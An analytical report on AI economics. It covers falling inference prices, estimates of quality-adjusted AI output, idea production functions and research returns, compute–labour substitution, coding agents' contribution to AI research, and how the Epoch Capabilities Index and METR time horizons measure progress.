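Competition among sellers of closed models could explain some of the difference. The choice of scores also matters. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for models in the highest band of science scores but only 1.7-fold in the lowest, so an average depends on how many newly reached scores it includes. Their data also start later than the other study's and come from different benchmarks. Before any adjustment, their estimate for mathematics was 11.7-fold a year, with an interval of 5.3 to 25.9, so the two studies differ little on that subject.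 It is unknown how much of the remaining difference comes from sellers' margins.

Zhu (2026) found a much slower price decline in *The Price of Intelligence*, using a price index for the whole market instead of following the cheapest model. A traditional index compares each product's price with its price a month earlier. AI companies seldom change the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price, so a traditional index misses the improvement. The traditional index fell by only 7% a year from January 2025 to July 2026.

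Zhu estimated how prices change at constant capability by regressing each month's listed prices on the month and on a capability score that pools many benchmarks. The price of constant capability fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, with an interval of 10% to 59%. Half of the total change came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The price did not fall from January to July 2026.

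The index gives every listing equal weight, including models that few people use. For 56 models with usage data in 2025, the price fell about 7-fold a year unweighted and about 21-fold when Zhu weighted models by use. The estimate is also sensitive to the capability score. When Zhu removed six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models barely changed, but the estimated price decline slowed. In one version of the calculation, it went from 2.4-fold to 1.5-fold a year (0.89 to 0.38 in logarithms), because a given gain in capability then corresponded to a smaller difference in price.

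These prices are per token. Zhu could not establish that the quality-adjusted price per completed task had fallen, but the data for that calculation covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, too few to test the 13-fold estimate.

### From spending to quality-adjusted output

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, used falling prices to estimate how fast total US AI output is growing. They first converted projections of data centres' power use into operating hours for each type of chip, because computation rises with power use for a given mix of chips.

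Multiplying those hours by rental prices gave spending on AI compute of $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, an increase of 145% and then 142%. Multiplying the hours by the chips' speed gave physical capacity, which grew faster than spending, by 212% and then 214%, because newer chips do more work per dollar. Capacity reached the equivalent of 10.7 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2025.

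To adjust inference for quality, Korinek and McKelvey grouped models on OpenRouter, an online marketplace, by performance and tracked the cheapest model in each group. The price per token fell about 35-fold a year. But the length of responses to benchmark questions grew by a factor of 2.2 a year, so they divided 35 by 2.2 to estimate that the price of an answer fell about 16-fold a year. For training, they used the efficiency growth that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated from language models up to 2023. They call this a threefold gain a year, but their results imply 2.83, or a doubling every eight months.

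They assumed that companies use half of their compute for inference and half for research and training. For 2025, the calculation runs:

inference output: 2.42 (growth in spending) × 15.9 (fall in price) = 38.5

training output: 3.14 (growth in compute) × 2.83 (growth in efficiency) = 8.9

total output: (38.5 + 8.9) / 2 = 23.7

Capacity grew 3.14-fold and output per unit of capacity 7.55-fold, which together multiplied output by 23.7, or growth of about 2,270%. Rounding the two factors down to 3 and 7 gives 21, or growth of 2,000%. The inference line uses spending instead of capacity because the fall in price already includes cheaper chips, and using capacity would count them twice.

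The quality adjustment contributes more than the chips do, and it is also much less certain. Keeping the other 2025 figures and substituting other estimates of the price fall gives:

| Source of the inference price | Annual fall | Inference output | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and McKelvey | 15.9-fold | 38.5-fold | 23.7-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | 13-fold | 31.5-fold | 20.2-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, best-value models on science | 5.3-fold | 12.9-fold | 10.9-fold |
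| Zhu, price per token | 1.7-fold | 4.0-fold | 6.5-fold |

Output grows faster than physical capacity in every row, but the growth rate ranges from about 550% to 2,270%. In the last row, most of the quality gain comes from the assumed improvement in training.

The total also depends on how growth is averaged. Korinek and McKelvey get 23.7-fold when they weight the growth of inference and training by each one's share of spending at the start of the year. Economists often combine start-year and end-year weights in a Fisher index, as Korinek and McKelvey do elsewhere in the paper. Doing so here would reduce the total to about 18.5-fold.

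They also had to assume stable profit margins, because they measured spending from the cost of compute but quality from selling prices. If the average markup fell from 2 to 1.5 in a year, a 16-fold fall in price would reflect only a 12-fold fall in cost, and they would overstate the growth of output by a third. They cite evidence that margins on inference are positive but modest, which limits how far margins could have fallen but doesn't rule out an error of this size.

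Even an accurate figure would measure benchmark performance, which is only loosely linked to economic value. A company that gets a correct answer for 1 cent instead of 16 saves 15 cents, but the answer is worth no more to it than before. As an upper bound, Korinek and McKelvey calculate that the quality gain would have added 2 percentage points to US economic growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025 if all of it had passed into final goods and services.

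### Why the newest models and total spending cost more

The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score can fall while the price of running the best model rises, because the best model is a different product each year. It may be larger than its predecessor and usually reasons for longer. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, while the cost of matching older scores fell sharply.

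Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut one of its charges by 75% for Claude Fable 5.1. The model still cost more per task than Fable 5 on a broad set of tests ($3.69 compared with $3.14) because its reasoning and answers were more expensive.

Some of the progress in benchmark scores comes from spending more on each answer. Among best-value models on the science test, Gundlach and colleagues found that the log-odds of a correct answer rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 at constant cost, so higher spending was associated with about half of the improvement. On mathematics, holding cost constant reduced the yearly rise only from 2.6 to 2.2. Doing so made no difference among the seven record-setting models on the science test, but seven models are too few to settle the question.

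New AI abilities that start out expensive can become cheap quickly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives a hypothetical example in which the first AI system able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model does so for $50,000. If the price fell tenfold a year, the same job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Epoch AI expects such falls to slow eventually, because a model below some minimum size probably can't do the job at all.

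Total spending also depends on how much people buy. A customer who buys more than 13 times as many answers pays more in total, even if the price of each answer falls 13-fold. Tom's Hardware reports that token use grew more than 25-fold in a year as capable models became cheaper, and many of those tokens came from newer models doing work that older ones could not do.

Developers must also pay to create the next model, and that cost has been rising about 3.5-fold a year. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. These totals include serving customers as well as training and research, so they can grow quickly even while older capabilities become far cheaper to use.

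## The labour and compute that produce efficiency gains

When training compute is the only input counted in a measure of AI progress, the effects of research fall into the residual, the part of progress that input growth doesn't explain. If research were also counted as an input, some or all of the efficiency gains would be attributed to growth in the number of researchers and the compute used for experiments. The share would depend on how much efficiency improves as these research inputs grow.

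### The idea production function

Economists describe this relationship with an idea production function. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use a version by the economist Charles Jones:

growth of A = δ × A^(−β) × R^λ

A is efficiency, R is the amount of research and δ is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much progress speeds up when more research happens at once. Doubling the research doubles the growth rate if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.41 if λ is 0.5, perhaps because people duplicate each other's work. The exponent β sets how much harder improvements become as efficiency rises. If β is 1, doubling efficiency halves the growth rate that the same research produces.

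Suppose efficiency grows at a steady rate. The left-hand side is then constant, so R^λ must rise exactly as fast as A^β:

λ × growth of R = β × growth of A

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of R

The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research. If it equals 1, a research input that triples every year keeps efficiency tripling every year. If the research input then stops growing, efficiency still improves, but more slowly. When β is 1, efficiency rises by the same absolute amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage. A constant research input keeps efficiency growing at a constant rate only if β is zero.

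A rough calculation suggests that input growth could account for the whole AI residual. OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose 1.8-fold from 2024 to 2025, and chips gave about 1.5 times as much performance per dollar, so its research compute grew about 2.7-fold. If efficiency grew threefold and compute were the only research input, the returns to research would be log 3 / log 2.7, or about 1.1. This ratio is not evidence that compute growth caused the efficiency gains, because one can be calculated for any two series that grow exponentially.

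### Falling research productivity

The best-known estimate for a whole economy comes from Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, who argued in 2020 that ideas are getting harder to find. Erdil and colleagues report that, in the Bloom team's data, US total factor productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 while research input grew by 5.15%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives returns of 0.27, and the Bloom team's own method gives 0.32. At 5.15% a year, research input grows nearly 30-fold in 66 years, so if productivity growth held steady, each unit of research contributed about a thirtieth as much growth at the end as at the start.

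Erdil and colleagues got a similar ratio from the same data, but they doubt that the data show research causing growth. The two series rose almost in parallel, with a correlation of 0.974, so the 67 years of data contain about as much information for estimating λ and β separately as three independent years would. They could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that adding researchers had no effect. They conclude that anyone who believes research drove the growth needs other reasons to believe it.

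They also studied several kinds of software. Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose volunteers test proposed changes by playing games. They measured research by the number of tests completed each day, and efficiency by the fall in compute needed for a given strength of play. For the other kinds of software, they measured research by the number of people who published papers.

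| Field | Returns to research | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | not given (standard error 0.15) |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Logic solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The last four estimates each use a single figure for long-run progress, so they depend heavily on the researchers' prior assumptions. A simple ratio can be very misleading. In chess, Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its tests by 23%, and the ratio of the two gives returns of 2.4, nearly three times the fitted value. The same error could affect the figure of 1.1 for OpenAI.

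Returns of 1 are an important threshold if AI systems do the research. Suppose that research input then grows in proportion to efficiency, because more efficient systems do more research on the same chips. Putting A in place of R gives:

growth of A = δ × A^(λ−β)

Progress speeds up by itself if λ is larger than β, and slows down if it is smaller. All the estimates of λ/β in the table except the one for chess are above 1, but only the interval for logic solvers excludes values below 1.

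### Can researchers make up for missing compute?

So far R has been a single quantity, but AI research uses both labour and compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. It is the percentage by which companies raise their ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one eventually limits progress.

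If labour and compute are complements and start with equal weight, unlimited labour multiplies research input by at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)). That is 2 if σ is 0.5, about 30 if it is 0.83 and 512 if it is 0.9. Tom Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses 0.83 and gets the same limit. A commenter objected that the ratio of labour to compute in AI has changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard bottleneck. Davidson found this persuasive and moved towards a higher σ, but thought the objection weaker if research depends on experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs.

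Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Their first equation was:

log(research compute per employee) = constant + σ × log(wage / price of compute)

This gave a σ of 2.58. Compute had become far cheaper relative to researchers, and companies had responded by using far more of it per employee, as they would if the two were substitutes.

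The second equation measured compute in near-frontier experiments instead of operations. A company whose largest model is ten times bigger needs ten times the compute for each such experiment. The equation therefore included the logarithm of training compute, and adding this term lowered the estimate of σ to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements. Operations had become cheaper, but models had grown so fast that a near-frontier experiment had become more expensive relative to wages.

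The data can't show which equation is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run constant. Training compute also appears on both sides of the second equation, which helps explain why the equation accounts for 98% of the variation. It also means that headcount is almost the only thing left for prices to explain.

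The first result is not robust either. With data from 2020 onwards, σ falls to 1.49, and with a different way of calculating compute prices, it falls to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but a σ of 0.89 would make compute and labour complements rather than substitutes.

Better efficiency may also let a company run more experiments. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the company can train twice as many such models with the same chips. This helps if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed ability, but not if they need experiments close to the size of the latest model, because the company will use the same method to train a better one.

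Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the data and assumptions behind this debate are less reliable than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve them. Companies usually add staff and chips at the same time, so researchers can seldom tell from their records what either would do alone. Experimenters could give similar research teams different amounts of compute and compare their progress.

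### How companies divide their research compute

Whitfill and Wu assumed that other uses of compute cost a third as much as final training runs. Denain and Wu later found that final runs made up only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, which would mean other uses cost about nine times as much. The two figures may be based on different definitions of training, since Denain and Wu count scaling experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models among the other uses. Assuming the wrong ratio would bias σ only if the ratio changed over time.

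Companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because they can copy what already works. MiniMax seems to fit this prediction, since its final training runs took up more than twice the share of spending that OpenAI's did. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai also trails the frontier, and its share is close to OpenAI's. When Denain and Wu leave out the final runs for MiniMax's video models, MiniMax's share falls to about the same level as Z.ai's, though that figure is too low because total spending still includes experiments for those models.

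Solow's method would weight labour and compute by their shares of cost, but public figures are rarely detailed enough for this. Epoch AI breaks down spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, but can't separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses.

Companies can also move compute between projects quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. The following week, the number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%, but about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. Limiting one kind of experiment may therefore do little to reduce total compute use.

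### What a 1% improvement costs

Outsiders can observe both research effort and results in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text using eight Nvidia H100 chips, but may change almost anything else. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes, a 33-fold speedup, or about sixfold a year. Part of the speedup came from using the chips more efficiently rather than from doing fewer operations.

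In July 2026, METR estimated how much human work this had taken. Its researchers interviewed two leading contributors, had a language model estimate the hours spent on each record, and adjusted the model's estimates upwards to match the interviews. The total was about 1,650 hours, or $250,000 at $150 an hour. In the early records, when contestants mostly copied known techniques, each 1% improvement cost about $200 of labour. From the 19th record onwards, it took about 16 hours of labour, costing about $2,500.

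Much of that increase probably reflects the move from copying to inventing. METR estimates that an original change takes about eight times as much effort per 1% gain as a borrowed one, because whoever had the borrowed idea first already did the work of developing it. The later effort per 1% gain stayed stable while training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. In the idea production function, this means β is close to zero, so ideas did not get harder to find. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

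The cost figure is also very uncertain. It leaves out around 500 further hours that one contributor had spent thinking and talking about ideas. It leaves out compute too, because both contributors had spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on it across all their records. One of them said that the bottleneck was ideas, not compute, but experiments on a model that trains in minutes need little compute, so this is weak evidence about the bottleneck at the frontier.

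METR then gave six AI models the same task, starting from the 78th record, with up to $10,000 each for tokens and chips. It measured each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than a human for the same money only below that budget.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, achieved an improvement of a little over 1%, which matched what people would achieve with $3,300. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas from the two strongest models, but called the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs".

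These horizons depend heavily on the cost of human work. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 falls to $120 if people need only $1,000 for each 1%, and rises to $14,400 if they need $10,000. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of most agents' costs, while the human figure covers only labour. The agents used compute where people used judgement, but still found few large improvements. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since then.

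### Counting agents as labour, compute or efficiency

Agents already do a large amount of research work inside AI companies. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours each) for every human workday. By October, each researcher was using 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* describes the growth in dollars. In its November report, OpenAI puts the median researcher's daily use at $2,400 at the prices it charges customers, and the 90th percentile at $23,000.

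Such agents could count as labour, compute or efficiency, and Whitfill and Wu's model shows how the three fit together:

research labour = H + (A × K / c)

H is the number of human researchers, K is the inference compute that runs agents, c is the compute that one agent needed at the start, and A is the improvement in efficiency since then. If a company triples the compute for its agents and better methods cut the compute each agent needs to a third, the agents' labour grows ninefold. On a logarithmic scale, half of that growth comes from compute and half from efficiency.

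It makes sense to count agents as labour in producing ideas, then divide the growth of that labour between chips and better methods. Including only people and experiment compute would leave the agents' whole contribution in the residual, while adding both the agents' labour and the chips they run on would count them twice. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats inference compute and experiment compute as separate inputs, since a company could have plenty of agents but too few chips to test their ideas.

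The next problem is how much an agent's workday is worth compared with a person's. Solow's method would use prices. At METR's $150 an hour, a researcher's eight-hour day costs $1,200, so at OpenAI's list prices the median researcher's agents would count for twice as much as the researcher. But OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, and its staff value agents much less than those prices imply. In answer to separate questions about what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, the median responses were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its compute.

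These answers imply weights for labour and compute. Suppose a team's output is labour^a × compute^(1−a), and its members consider the two trades equally bad. Then:

0.6^a = 0.7^(1−a)

This gives a = 0.41, so compute matters somewhat more than headcount. It also implies that the agents multiply the team's output by 1 / 0.6^0.41, or about 1.23. The calculation treats two median answers to hypothetical questions as precise, and people may misjudge how they would cope with such cuts. Still, the calculation suggests a much smaller effect than the number of agent-workdays does.

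One reason for the gap is that agents do some research tasks much better than others. They succeed without help in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs, but in only 25% of attempts to write code for serving models. They also contribute more labour than ideas. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they had developed ideas with an agent.

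The research tasks that agents can't do limit how much automating the other tasks helps. In Tadepalli's model, if AI can do a share s of research tasks, unlimited AI labour multiplies research capacity by at most 1 / (1−s)^(1/(1−σ)), where σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Automating the last few tasks raises this limit far more than automating the first few. With σ at 0.5, the limit is fourfold when half of the tasks are automated and a hundredfold when nine tenths are.

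### From faster researchers to faster progress

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines*, from April 2026, estimates how a gain in research labour affects AI progress. It distinguishes serial labour, which doubles if everyone works twice as fast, from parallel labour, which doubles if a company doubles its staff with equally good people. Doubling parallel labour is worth much less, because new staff can't speed up steps that must happen one after another. Agents provide a good deal of parallel labour. During peak use, two thirds of OpenAI's researchers run at least four agents at once.

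Redwood Research uses this formula:

speed of research progress = (serial labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

If serial labour becomes four times as fast and compute stays the same, research goes 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. Redwood Research assumes that two thirds of AI progress comes from efficiency and one third from larger training runs, so overall progress would be 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75, times as fast. Labour would have to become about 5.3 times as fast to double the rate of overall progress. Redwood guessed, with low confidence, that Anthropic's labour was actually 1.55 times as fast, which implies that overall progress was about 1.2 times as fast.

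The result depends on both the labour exponent and the share of past progress that came from efficiency. Redwood Research considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and with these the fourfold labour speedup gives 1.3 or 2.1 times as much progress. If compute grows fivefold and efficiency threefold a year, efficiency contributes 41% of progress instead of two thirds, and the central result falls to about 1.5.

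Thomas Kwa of METR estimated the labour speedup in July 2026 from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helped only with coding, their output rose by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. The estimate barely changes if coding and other work are complements or substitutes. If they are strong complements, researchers would have moved time from coding to other work, so AI must have made coding far more than eight times as fast to produce that much code.

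The estimate is more sensitive to the quality of the code. AI may write longer code for the same purpose, and researchers may produce programs they would never have bothered to write by hand. In a survey, METR (2026) asked separately about the speed and the value of AI-assisted work, because people can finish tasks much faster without producing much more value. Kwa allows for some of these problems and estimates a labour speedup of about 2.5, though others at METR disagree. In Redwood Research's formula, a labour speedup of 2.5 makes research about 1.7 times as fast.

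Kwa estimates that compute is tripling every year, which multiplies research input by 3^0.45, or about 1.6. By this estimate, one year's growth in compute speeds up research about as much as coding agents have so far. Much of the speedup a company reports may therefore come from compute. OpenAI, for example, reports a record number of experiments per researcher but notes that its available compute had also grown significantly.

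### If compute growth slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume a tight link between compute and efficiency in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). They forecast the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability. Their formula is:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

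If compute grew half as fast, the horizon would take twice as long to double. The idea production function can explain why efficiency gains would not make up for the slower compute growth. If research input grows in step with compute, the steady rate of efficiency growth is proportional to the rate of compute growth, so both slow together.

Suppose again that compute has been growing fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, and that compute growth then halves on a logarithmic scale, to about 2.2-fold a year. If efficiency growth is independent of compute, effective compute still grows 6.7-fold a year, or 70% of the earlier pace in logarithms. If efficiency growth depends entirely on compute, it halves too, and effective compute grows only 3.9-fold a year, half the earlier pace in logarithms. The slowdown in efficiency would probably take time to appear, because researchers would still be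 working through ideas from earlier experiments.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker applied their formula to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030. In the resulting forecast, the delays in reaching milestones are longer for longer tasks and higher reliability, because models reach the easier milestones while compute is still growing quickly and the harder ones after that growth slows. OpenAI's spending has not slowed yet. It has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

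Automated research could weaken the link between compute and efficiency. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models a case where AI systems have taken over AI research and the supply of compute stays fixed. In that case, research labour grows in proportion to the level of software, so efficiency can keep rising without new chips.

Whether efficiency would rise ever faster depends on the returns to research and the weight of labour. In Redwood Research's formula, labour has an exponent of 0.55, so self-sustaining acceleration would require returns of at least 1 / 0.55, or about 1.8, instead of 1. Of the five kinds of software that Erdil and colleagues studied, only logic solvers have a central estimate that high. If labour and compute are complements, as in Whitfill and Wu's second equation, a fixed supply of experiments would eventually stop the acceleration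 even with high returns, unless ideas became easier to find as efficiency rose.

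## Benchmark scores set against compute

According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The training compute of the largest runs grew about fivefold a year throughout, so developers seem to have started getting much more out of each unit of training compute. That conclusion depends on what a point on the index measures and on whether training compute was the only input that mattered.

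### How the ECI is built

A single benchmark covers a narrow range of ability. GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while recent models get nearly everything right on tests from a few years ago. To compare models from different years, Epoch AI links tests of different difficulty using item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams.

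Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the basic equation. Written in log-odds, it is:

log-odds of score = s × (C − D)

C is the model's capability, or ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and a model whose capability equals D should score 50%. The slope s determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes that level.

A benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with ECI. WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At 150, it should score 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

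C, D and s are chosen together to best fit all the available scores. The fit does not use release dates or training compute, so nothing in the calculation forces capability to rise steadily. Epoch AI then sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) a score of 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150, which makes one point a twentieth of the distance between them. The zero is arbitrary, so a score of 150 doesn't mean 50% more capability than a score of 100.

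A model's overall score predicts most of its benchmark results fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explains 81% of the variation on average. But one number can't describe a model completely. Ho, Denain and colleagues, who developed the method, found that Claude models did better than their overall scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images.

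### How the time horizon is built

METR's time horizon uses nearly the same equation, but the difficulty of each task comes from timing people instead of from models' scores:

log-odds of success = a × (log h − log t)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon and a is a slope. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. At 80% success the log-odds are log 4, so if a is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude Mythos Preview fits this ratio, with a horizon of about 16 hours at 50% and 4 hours at 80%.

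The natural unit of progress is a doubling of the length of tasks a model can complete with the same reliability. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the 50% horizons of well-known models: 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR can only put an upper limit on a model's horizon if it has tasks the model fails.

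Ho and colleagues found that capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Epoch AI's *FAQ* estimates that a doubling of the horizon corresponded to about 5 ECI points when the index was launched. At that rate, the horizon doubles about every 4 months if scores rise by 14 points a year, and every 10 months if they rise by 6.

### Does a higher score show how much better a model is?

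*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI benchmarks can rank models but don't measure the distance between them. Similarly, a student who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than one who gets 4, but the scores don't show that the first student is 50% better. Claims that progress is speeding up or slowing down depend on the distances between models.

A time horizon that doubles every few months shows accelerating progress when measured in minutes, but steady progress when measured in doublings. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719 minutes. This one update added more minutes than all previous AI research combined, but it added 1.3 doublings to a long series of earlier ones. Lewis suggests that a doubling may be closer to an equal step in ability, because the time people need grows exponentially with the difficulty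 of a task, but admits that this is a matter of interpretation.

The distances between ECI scores come from the index's equation, which assumes that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and slope. On any one benchmark, a rise from 27% to 50% therefore counts as the same gain as a rise from 73% to 88%. A different curve could fit the data equally well and space the models differently. This alone probably doesn't matter much for long-run trends, since Lewis found a correlation of about 0.97 between models' ECI scores and their rank order.

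A more serious problem is that the tests changed at about the same time as the models. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly covering mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Lewis calculates that their slopes are about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks. If people add tests that suit the newest models, the index gradually becomes a measure of what those models do best, and some of the apparent acceleration could come from the change in tests.

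### Three measures that sped up and one that didn't

One reply is that the acceleration also appears in other measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two indices, one built from several mathematics benchmarks and the other from WeirdML alone. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a given date and checked how well they predicted the next six months. It then moved the date forward and repeated the test.

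For the first three measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved 2 to 3 times as fast. Several curves that keep getting steeper predicted nearly as well, so the data can't show whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up. For WeirdML, a single straight line worked best.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the exception. The first is that WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of work. The second is that only about a year of data predates reasoning models, which makes a change in the pace of progress hard to detect.

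Lewis instead suggests that the acceleration may come from a change in the mix of tests. WeirdML, the measure that shows no acceleration, is a single benchmark with a single slope, so its mix could not change. METR's suite combines a set of very short software tasks with a set of longer ones, and progress speeds up at roughly the point where models move from one set to the other. The ECI and the time horizon may share this flaw, in which case their agreement adds little evidence of a real acceleration. Lewis calls the evidence for this explanation far from conclusive.

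A change in the mix of tests can't explain a jump on a test that stayed the same, such as o1's large gain over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. So progress on at least some tasks probably sped up, but how much it sped up is much less certain. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at about 210 days historically and 135 days in 2025, which makes progress only about 1.6 times as fast. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of capability growth rose 1.95-fold in April 2024, several months before the first reasoning model. In simulations without any acceleration, their method still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

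The gains may also be narrow. The three measures that sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that other kinds of work may not have improved as quickly.

Some estimates of efficiency don't depend on the distances between scores. If an old method needs ten times as much compute as a new one to reach a given score, stretching or squeezing the score scale doesn't change that ratio, because equal scores stay equal. But if the old method has never reached that score, researchers have to extrapolate its curve of score against compute, and the shape of that curve depends on the scale.

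### How many points compute can buy

Ho and colleagues used three generations of Meta's Llama models to separate the effect of compute from that of methods, and their results give a rough estimate of how many ECI points extra compute adds. On the paper's original scale, each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute added 0.168 to capability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 on that scale and GPT-5 scored 2.65, a difference of 0.84, which corresponds to 20 points on today's ECI. A tenfold increase in training compute therefore adds about 9 ECI points, and a fivefold increase about 6. Estimates for the fivefold increase range from 5 to 8 points when each Llama generation is taken separately.

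Fivefold annual growth in compute could thus account for all of the earlier trend of 6 points a year, but less than half of the current 14. Taken literally, this means that better methods contributed nothing before reasoning models arrived, which contradicts most statistical studies. The likely explanation is that most record-setting models between GPT-4 and GPT-5 used less than 3 times GPT-4's training compute, which would account for only about 4 of the 24 points that the best score gained over that period.

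Greenblatt counted GPT-5 among the training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, so compute may have contributed more in its case. But even if it used ten times GPT-4's compute, most of the 24 points would have come from something else.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. GPT-5 very likely used less training compute, but it has an ECI of 150, compared with 137.6 for GPT-4.5. The gap is about a year's progress on the current trend.

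OpenAI put a great deal of compute into pretraining GPT-4.5, which answers without reasoning first. For GPT-5, it relied much more on reinforcement learning, which taught the model to try an approach, check the result and change course.

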